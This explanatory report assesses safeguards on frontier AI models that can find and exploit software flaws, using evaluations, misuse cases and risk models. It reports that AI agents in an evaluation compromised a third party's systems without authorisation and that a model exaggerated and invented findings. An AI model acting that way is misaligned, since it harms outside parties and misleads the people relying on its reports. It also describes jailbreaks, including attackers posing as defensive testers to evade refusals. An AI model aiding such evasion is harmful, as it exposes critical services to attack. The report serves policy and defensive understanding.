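# Are Current Safeguards Enough for AI Models That Can Break Into Critical Systems?

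## The models, the safeguards and the question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write computer code, and a model that does this well can also find mistakes in other people's code, including mistakes that let intruders in. Since April 2026 the strongest frontier models have found previously unknown security flaws, built working attacks on them and taken over simulated company networks without human help. This matters most for critical systems, the computer systems whose failure would disrupt essential services such as power, water, hospitals, payments or telecommunications. Most of the public evidence concerns models from two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, which have added protections against misuse. Regulators, legislators and company boards now have to judge whether those protections are enough, often without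 inside access to either the models or the protections.

### From a flaw to an intrusion

A hypothetical water company's website lets customers upload scanned documents. The program that opens the scans has a mistake that makes it run instructions hidden inside a file if the file is malformed in a particular way. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. It may cause no harm for fifteen years, because ordinary customers never send such a file. Then someone notices the mistake and builds a file that triggers it. That file is an exploit, meaning working code or steps that use a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. The intrusion begins when the attacker uploads the file and gains control of the web server. The server is rarely the final target, so the attacker looks for another flaw, or a password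 someone left in the wrong place, to get into the next machine, and keeps moving from machine to machine towards the computers that staff use to run the pumps.

A patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, would have prevented all this, but somebody has to write it and the water company has to install it. If the software's maintainers do not know about the flaw, no patch exists, and the vulnerability is called a zero-day. Publishing a patch also creates a risk, because attackers can use the announcement to find the flaw and exploit it on machines that have not yet been patched. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) mentions a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A company that installs patches once a month is exposed for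 much longer than that.

Many flaws used to survive because few people had the skill to find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of what changed with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the company announced in April 2026:

- The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
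- It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.
- It found several flaws in the Linux kernel and chained them together, so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine.

The Linux case shows the second stage of the water company example in real software, where an attacker turns limited access into full control. The maintainers have since patched all of these flaws. This account comes from the model's developer, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined the same model that month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model an improvement over earlier frontier models, most clearly in attacks that take many steps.

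### Why the same skill serves both sides

Finding flaws is dual use, meaning it is useful to both defenders and attackers, because both start with the same steps. A maintainer who wants to repair the water company's document reader has to find the mistake first. She then often has to prove that it is real by building a file that triggers it, because a long list of suspected flaws without proof mostly wastes the time of whoever must fix them. An attacker also finds the mistake and builds the file, but then uploads the file instead of writing a patch. A request to check some code for flaws can therefore be identical whether it comes from a maintainer or an attacker, and a safeguard that blocks the request stops the repair along with the attack.

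Governments and developers agree that AI models that can find vulnerabilities help both defenders and attackers. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that this ability helps software developers but will also let malicious actors exploit systems faster and on a larger scale. They agree less about which side will benefit more. Anthropic sees a chance to give defenders a lasting advantage, since the same models can clean up old software and write new software with fewer bugs. Dave Chismon of the UK's NCSC, which advises organisations on defence, is more pessimistic, at least about the near term. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported Chismon's view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

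The case for Chismon's side is fairly simple. An attacker needs only one way in and loses little when an attempt fails, but a hospital that lets an AI agent rewrite its systems can cause its own outage if the changes are wrong. The case for Anthropic's side depends on how much of the repair work gets done before attackers have comparable tools and on whether operators install the repairs, neither of which a better model can settle by itself.

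The quantity that matters when judging safeguards is uplift, which is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. A frontier model that finds the water company's flaw adds little if a free scanning tool would have found it too, but a great deal if only a handful of specialists in the world could have.

### The layers of protection

No developer relies on a single barrier. Between a person with bad intentions and a damaged critical system there are usually seven kinds of protection:

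- Usage rules: the developer's terms forbid customers to use the model for attacks.
- Training to refuse: the developer trains the model itself to turn down harmful requests.
- Classifiers: smaller AI systems inspect requests and answers and block those they judge harmful.
- Monitoring and account bans: the developer looks for signs of abuse, including patterns across many conversations, and closes the accounts behind it.
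- Access controls: the developer keeps the less restricted version for vetted users, in a scheme called trusted access.
- Pre-release testing: the developer and outside bodies measure what the model can do, and try to defeat its safeguards, before the public can use it.
- The target's ordinary cyber defences: the operator installs patches, requires strong logins, separates its networks and watches for intruders.

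The developer controls all but the last of these layers. Usage rules give the developer grounds for closing an account, but they don't stop anyone who means to break them. Testing shows how far the other layers can be relied on, but it doesn't block anything itself. To judge this, evaluators run safeguards-off tests, in which they disable the model's cyber protections to measure its full ability. They often do so on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks and defence. Besides AISI, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department.

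Attackers usually defeat refusals and classifiers with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak is universal if it works across most harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks matter far more because whoever finds one can pass it on to people with no skill. Developers layer safeguards partly so that one jailbreak is not enough. An attacker who gets the model to comply may still trigger a classifier, and one who evades the classifier may still lose the account a day later. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. If the same wording fools both the model and the classifier, having both is little better than having one. The risk that remains after all safeguards are counted is called the residual risk.

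Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how much can depend on these layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same underlying weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. The public product therefore differs from the restricted one only in its classifiers and access rules. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company had set the safeguards to be "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so that some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model.

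These layers have to cover more than misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) separates two routes to serious harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking actions that nobody authorised. The second has already happened on a small scale. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents working through a cyber evaluation compromised a third party's systems. Usage rules and account bans don't help in such a case, because there is no malicious customer to ban. That leaves the model's training, monitoring that can halt it mid-task, and whatever isolates it from the outside world. The target's defences face much the same problem whether a person directs the attack or the model acts on its own.

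### April to December 2026

Four events mark how the question became urgent.

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release, giving access to selected companies and maintainers of critical software under the name Project Glasswing.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to vetted users; within days a US government order leads it to suspend both, and Fable 5 returns on 1 July.
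- 1 September: OpenAI rates its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level, and releases it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.
- 1 December: AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra have solved its hardest cyber range, with their safeguards disabled.

The first two entries are only nine weeks apart. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks, and it had considered Mythos Preview too risky to release in April. It put a model of that class on general sale because it trusted its new safeguards. OpenAI reasoned similarly in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and invent methods of exploiting them, with no human directing the work. The overview then lists the stronger protections that OpenAI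 added for the release. Both companies have in effect accepted that their models have these abilities, so the public is relying on the protections.

### Two halves of one question

Whether current safeguards are enough depends on two things. The first is whether the AI models' safeguards hold against people who try to bypass them. The second is whether critical systems' existing defences can cope when those safeguards fail, or when an attacker uses a model that has none.

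A good answer to either half of the question makes the other less pressing. If the water company patches quickly and has cut its pumps off from its website, a jailbreak somewhere else does it little harm. If the safeguards on every capable model held, badly defended systems would at least have time to improve. But evidence about one half is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that a test with the safeguards disabled does not reflect how the models perform in public use, so the December result is not evidence about whether the safeguards work. It is useful evidence about how well systems are defended, but incomplete, because the simulated network had no human defenders, as Zorz (2026) pointed out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

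The answer can also differ by developer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, whereas Anthropic judged the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. These assessments show that safeguards vary in strength, but they can't be used to rank the two companies, because one is an outside test of an older product, the other is a developer's summary of the evidence on its own product, and OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its protection. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. People who run such a model on their own machines can strip out its refusals, and the developer has no way to run a classifier or close an account.

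It also differs by attacker. A state intelligence service can spend months on a jailbreak or try to steal a vetted user's login. Ordinary criminals seem so far to use much simpler methods. In late November the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the agency attributed this to attackers combining ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Against attackers who run open models, even a perfect classifier on Fable 5 or Astra would have made no difference, so targets have to rely on their own defences.

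Those defences were in poor shape before AI arrived. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, who warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents and blamed "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit at scale. When Horne spoke on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws coming to light. The NCSC's later report does not quite contradict that, since attackers can use AI more often without the total number of successful attacks going up. But the evidence is changing within weeks, and a judgement made in the summer of 2026 would already need to be reviewed.

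Targets differ most of all. Irregular, a firm that tests the offensive abilities of AI models, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Yet OpenAI reported that in expert-led tests the same model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Both findings can be true, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two teams attacked different things. The useful comparison for a utility's board is between its own network and the ones in the tests, including which protections were running and who, if anyone, was watching.

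## Deciding which misuse to prevent and how much risk may remain

A board can judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient only after someone has named an attacker, a target and a tolerated level of harm. The same safeguards could easily stop a teenager from defacing a water company's website and do very little against a foreign intelligence service that wants to stay unnoticed in the company's network for a year.

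A usable standard for water might be that the model must not help criminal groups cause more than one extra day-long outage in ten years across all regional suppliers. People can dispute the number, but unlike a statement such as "the model is safe to release", this standard could be checked against evidence.

Developers' own risk thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that nobody can show how far a safeguard reduces risk, or that the reduction is enough, without measuring the risk itself. They would like regulators to limit expected harm, meaning the average loss per year. But for critical systems, an average is a poor limit on its own. A hundred frauds a year of £10,000 each and a 1% annual chance of a £100 million blackout both have an expected loss of £1 million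 a year, but few regulators would treat them alike. Regulators probably also need to cap the chance of any single disaster above a certain size.

### What a model adds for each attacker

Murray and colleagues rank attackers on a five-step scale, from amateurs to the most capable states carrying out their top-priority operations, but three groups of attackers are enough for most decisions.

A model can supply the skill a novice lacks, at first through advice and increasingly by doing the work. The gain per person could be very large because novices start with almost no skill. But breaking in is only part of a crime, and a novice may still not know which data is worth stealing or how to collect a ransom without getting arrested.

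*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal group that is technically capable and seeks profit, but is short mainly of labour and lacks the resources of a state. Such a group doesn't care which victim pays. If attempts cost almost nothing, an AI agent that fails 99 times in 100 can still make money, and mistakes that would ruin a carefully targeted operation would then hardly matter. This raises the risk to small utilities, which used to be partly protected because attacking them wasn't worth a week of a skilled person's time.

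For a government that already has skilled hackers, a model mostly adds speed and lets the same people run more operations at once. Governments without such staff could gain more. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* (2026) argues that Mythos Preview could bring high-end hacking within reach of many more governments, as well as criminal groups.

The evidence that uplift shrinks as attackers' skill grows is weak. When Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack using the AI abilities of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of them. It rose most for amateur phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving access, and it fell for espionage by top-level states. That fall is somewhat doubtful, because the estimates came from language models playing security experts, and the team attributes the drop partly to how these simulated experts handled uncertainty.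 Beyond the phishing result, the team found no clear link between an attacker's level and the uplift.

Data from banned accounts also give little support for designing safeguards only around novices on the theory that experts gain nothing from AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score, and technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The type of help attackers requested was more informative. Most wanted help before an attack, and 69% used the model to develop tools, chiefly malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and those accounts had risk scores well above average.

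### The record of real misuse

In the first well-documented case of a model doing most of an intrusion, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write programs and run commands. Anthropic detected the activity in September 2025. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

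Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, including mapping networks, finding flaws, writing exploits, testing stolen logins and sorting the data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scanning to attack. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

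The operators got past the model's refusal training by posing as security staff running defensive tests. Monitoring did detect their sustained activity, but late. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated. The table compares four of its cases with one from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

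| Case | What the model did | What people did | What stopped it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state espionage against Ukrainian and European governments | Ran phishing, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malware whenever security products recognised it | Chose targets, adjusted the automated workflows | Anthropic disrupted the activity; it does not state what raised the alarm | Anthropic |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | Searched for exposed logins, spread through victims' systems, copied data | Set general goals, demanded payment | Account bans | Anthropic |
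| Chinese-speaking group with about 50 targets | Searched security products for zero-days around the clock, wrote and tested exploits | Designed the workflows, took part in the intrusions | Account bans, followed by extra monitoring | Anthropic |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist with 42 political and media targets | Helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, scouted targets, built a search service for stolen personal data | Chose targets, directed the agents, published the data | Anthropic disrupted the activity, after a month on stolen access | Anthropic |
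| Criminals planning mass exploitation of a web administration tool | Helped find a zero-day and write the exploit (Google's inference from the code) | Planned the campaign | Google found the exploit and alerted the vendor, possibly before any use | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

Anthropic does not credit a refusal or a classifier with ending any of the four operations it describes. This is weaker evidence against those safeguards than it seems, because an attempt that a classifier blocks at the first message doesn't become a case study. It does show that the attackers in the table got a long way before anyone stopped them. In the criminal zero-day case, the safeguard that worked was independent of the AI model. Google doesn't think Gemini was involved and has not identified the model that was.

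Outsiders also saw part of the Russian operation. In July 2026, Microsoft publicly described one of the operation's methods, which delivered malware to guests over hotel Wi-Fi.

Account bans are weak against attackers who use stolen API keys, because the traffic appears to the developer to come from a legitimate customer. Companies that build on a model identify themselves with these keys, which work much like passwords. The hacktivist ran the whole campaign on keys stolen from such companies, and an attacker in the ShinyHunters cases used one victim's key for about three weeks. Another Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed.

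All the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Fable's safeguards may be the reason, but the report covers cases only up to August, when Fable had been back on sale for about two months, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. The report therefore provides a lot of evidence about attackers but little about how well the newest safeguards work.

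The model played a smaller part in OpenAI's published cases. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT to develop pieces of malware, including tools for stealing logins. OpenAI banned the accounts, which it linked to the criminals through their own Telegram posts. In a separate case, it banned accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and scripting and whose activity fitted Chinese intelligence needs.

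Google's later findings describe attacks that involve less human work. CyberInsider reported on a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large login-theft operation in under six hours. In November, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported that the attackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces. An operator that watches its network has a chance of catching such an attack if someone can react quickly enough. Operators also have less time to install patches. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) described a system that produced exploits from patches with no human involved.

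In Anthropic's four cases in the table, the attackers mostly took data. None of the cases ended in a power cut or a closed hospital. The closest any came to physical disruption was a claim by ShinyHunters affiliates that they could control the charging current of home electric-car chargers.

### Risk compared with what?

Some of these attackers would have done damage without a model's help. How much of the harm counts against the model depends on the baseline it is compared with, and three baselines are worth considering.

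The broadest comparison is with a world without AI. Anthropic makes this comparison when it defines uplift as the extra harm that attackers cause with AI. Murray and colleagues also start from attackers who have no useful AI, and they can draw on real data because years of incident statistics predate widespread use of AI by attackers. But attackers now have AI, and the comparison attributes to each developer harm that attackers could do with another developer's model.

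Comparing a model with search engines and ordinary hacking tools better reflects an attacker's real alternatives. The Chinese campaign of 2025 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI used a similar baseline when it wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". Anthropic also found that none of its 2026 cases depended on an entirely new technique, yet single operators were handling dozens of victims, and some breaches took two or three hours. The uplift in these cases is close to nothing if measured by novelty, but it is large if measured by how many victims a criminal can get through in a month, which is surely the more relevant measure for a utility.

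The narrowest baseline is the next best model that the attacker could get. It is useful because it isolates what one developer's decision changes. Attackers do switch between models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that groups typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models, and that one actor had appeared in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigations. Just Security uses this baseline when it argues that withholding Mythos only gains time, because rivals will catch up. How much time depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind.

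Developers can also use this baseline to excuse weak safeguards. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each can truthfully claim that its model adds no risk, since attackers could use the other one, but together they have added a great deal. The baseline also rises with every release, so each small increase in risk can look harmless even as the increases add up.

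The sensible comparison depends on what the decision-maker controls. A regulator ruling on one model should compare it with the next best model and also ask what happens if every developer reasons the same way. A legislator writing rules for all developers can change attackers' access to AI as a whole, so a comparison with no AI, or with ordinary tools, makes more sense. A utility's board controls none of this and faces every attack, whoever's model made it possible, so it has no reason to subtract a baseline from the total.

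### A worked example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose criminals try to use a model for 2,000 attacks on water companies in a year. Safeguards stop 95% of the attempts, so 100 get through. Of those, 4% succeed, and each success costs £5 million.

2,000 × 5% × 4% × £5 million = £20 million

This £20 million is the residual risk from attacks that use the model. Without the model, the same criminals would have made the same 100 attempts with ordinary hacking tools and succeeded in 1% of them, causing £5 million of harm. The model therefore adds £15 million of harm a year. The 1,900 blocked attempts don't affect this difference, assuming those attackers use the same ordinary tools whether or not the model exists.

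The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input (all invented) | Central value | Range | Harm added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 500 to 10,000 | £3.75 million to £75 million |
| Share that get past safeguards | 5% | 0.5% to 100% | £1.5 million to £300 million |
| Success rate with the model | 4% | 2% to 8% | £5 million to £35 million |
| Success rate without the model | 1% | 3.5% to 0.5% | £2.5 million to £17.5 million |
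| Harm per success | £5 million | £1 million to £50 million | £3 million to £150 million |

The share of attempts that get past the safeguards changes the answer most. Its range is wide because a universal jailbreak that spreads among criminals could raise it from almost none to almost all. It is also very hard to measure, because a developer can count the attempts it catches but would also need to count the ones it missed. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are only some of those Anthropic caught. The proportion they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, but they say better detection may explain part of the rise. They also warn that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a calculation like this one cannot use them.

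Published modelling does not fill the gap. Murray and colleagues use a similar calculation, multiplying together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. But they assume that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous abilities, which amounts to setting the share at 100%, so their results are closer to an estimate of the risk from a model without safeguards.

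The other inputs are uncertain. Nine security experts estimated them for one ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock a smaller company's files and demand payment. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Some of their estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The research team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

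Success rates are less well documented than they appear. The French-speaking hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, a third, which is far above the 4% in the example. But Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, so this rate may not be typical, and breaking into a political party's website doesn't show how often attacks on a pumping station would succeed.

The sum also leaves out time. It counts each attempt as either blocked or successful, but the real cases often ended with a ban partway through the campaign, after some victims had lost data and before others had. A safeguard that cuts a campaign from three months to three days prevents harm even if it doesn't stop the first intrusion. The inputs also affect each other, since word of a working jailbreak would attract more attempts.

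With inputs this uncertain, it may be more useful to start from the harm a regulator will tolerate and calculate what share of attempts can be allowed past the safeguards. If the regulator will tolerate £20 million of added harm a year, and the other central values are unchanged, that share is up to 6.7%. Testers can check a developer's protections against that figure. If a successful attack costs £50 million instead of £5 million, the permitted share falls to about 0.7%.

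## Testing a model before release

The 4% success rate in that calculation is made up. Evaluators try to measure the real rate before a model is released by giving the model targets to attack and counting how often it gets in. They use substitute targets because nobody lets a model attack a working pumping station, and most disputes about the 2026 results concern how closely the substitutes resemble real targets.

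### Four kinds of test

Short tasks are the easiest tests to run. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a flawed program or a small simulated network, and a computer can check the answer. AISI has 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Evaluators can run such tasks in bulk on every new model, so they are useful for tracking progress. AISI found in May 2026 that the length of the tasks models could finish alone had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. But short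 tasks leave out much of what makes an intrusion hard, such as choosing which machine to try next or recovering from a dead end.

Exploit benchmarks start with flaws that are already public and measure how far a model gets towards a working exploit. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. In a July 2026 assessment, the most capable closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) could run code of their choice, the worst outcome for the victim, on an average of 20 of the 41. Because these benchmarks give the model the flaw, they provide little evidence of whether it can find zero-days, flaws the software's developer doesn't yet know about.

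Evaluators can also test a model on current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. This is closer to what an attacker does, but failure is hard to interpret because the model may have been too weak or the product may have had no flaw within reach.

A cyber range tests whether a model can link the steps of an attack. AISI builds its ranges as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, and the model usually starts at the point where an attacker has just gained access to the network. Finishing a range takes reliability as well as skill. If a chain has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, without retries, it completes the chain in 19% of attempts (0.95³²). At 98% per step, it completes 52%. Real models can retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain why a modest gain on short tasks can come with a much larger gain on a range.

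### Why evaluators remove the safeguards and spend heavily

If a model fails a test with its safeguards on, it may have lacked the skill, or a classifier may have stopped it. An attacker who later finds a jailbreak or steals a vetted user's login would be limited only by the model's skill, so evaluators need to measure that skill with the safeguards off.

A test sets only a lower bound on a model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves the model can do at least that much. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since a better prompt, better tools or another day of work might have changed the result.

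Budgets matter for the same reason. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long, and evaluators usually cap how many tokens a model may use on a task. When AISI raised the caps, both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier changed. Attackers set their own caps, and the sums are small for a criminal group. *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* (Fussell, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which Mythos wrote exploits that turned limited access to a Windows machine into full control, at roughly $2,000 each. An evaluator who stopped at $200 might have concluded that the model couldn't write such exploits.

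### AISI's cyber ranges

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In late March 2026 the NCSC reported that no public model could complete a simulated attack on an enterprise network, although the best ones got more than halfway. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

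Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the computers that run pumps, valves and turbines. No model, including GPT-5.5, could complete it until AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that this version succeeded in 3 of 10 tries. Cooling Tower is the most relevant of the three ranges for a water or power company, and it has the least published evidence.

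Zero Energy, the hardest range, came into use in November. The next table combines the results for all three ranges. The Zero Energy figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
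| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in a later report |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that perform similarly. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate of about 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes roughly one time in four. The Zero Energy result is much firmer, because a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 very probably has a true success rate above 78% on that range.

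A low success rate isn't very reassuring either. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Attempts against a single real company wouldn't be independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz lists protections it has that many real companies lack, including a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. The model started with a connection to the network but no login, and its task was to gain administrative control of the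 Windows systems in the research part.

Earlier ranges had a weak path built in, but AISI planted none in this one, so the models had to do their own security research. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for "a lot longer".

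AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model qualifies for that rating if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws, from minor to severe, in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy provides evidence mainly about the second condition, and only to the extent that one simulated company is representative of hardened targets in general.

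The range was easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that protects stored logins, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Because of the router fault, the 12 successes are best read as evidence of what the model can do once an attacker already has some access to the network. That is still alarming for any company that relies on its internal defences, and the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience.

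The test may also understate what the model can do. AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the model would help a human attacker. The range was also small, ran entirely on the company's own machines and had no real users, whereas most organisations depend on cloud services. It is hard to say whether these differences make real networks easier or harder to break into. Real networks have more parts to defend, and they have also had more years to accumulate forgotten accounts and old software that an attacker could find.

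### Software that people actually use

FrontierCyber, a test suite from the firm Irregular, tests models on current products, which avoids the question of whether a simulated network is realistic. Irregular sorted the suite's 226 challenges in advance by expected difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
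| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. But both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were not very accurate for these models. A board therefore shouldn't assume that its own systems are safe because experts would consider them hard to break into.

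The individual discoveries deserve more attention than the percentages. Astra found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database system and wrote an exploit that ran commands on the server. The flaw was still present in the latest release. Astra found another zero-day in the engine of a common web browser. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to alter or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the people responsible for the products and has withheld the technical details.

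Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy is compatible with its 38% on FrontierCyber. A network contains many products, settings and accounts, and an attacker needs only one combination that works. A single well-built product offers far fewer chances, which would also help explain why the fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests were not breached.

### The sceptics' case

Doubts about claims like these began with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model took full control in 72.4% of attempts in a test based on the Firefox browser. An independent security researcher read the company's report and found the details less impressive. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the bugs before Mythos Preview tried to exploit them, and the test used an imitation of Firefox with some security features missing. Anthropic also acknowledged that almost every successful run relied on the same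 two bugs, which now have patches. Without them, the success rate fell below 5%.

The researcher was right that the number was not a success rate against browsers, since it measured skill at exploiting two particular bugs. But it was a poor guide to the model as a whole. Two weeks after the April announcement, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the real browser. An attacker must also exploit the flaws it finds, and the later results are better evidence of that ability. Astra both found and exploited its browser flaw in Irregular's test, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web-page code away from the rest of the computer, so part of the earlier objection still applies. The evidence that a model can also get past the sandbox comes from OpenAI's tests of its own product.

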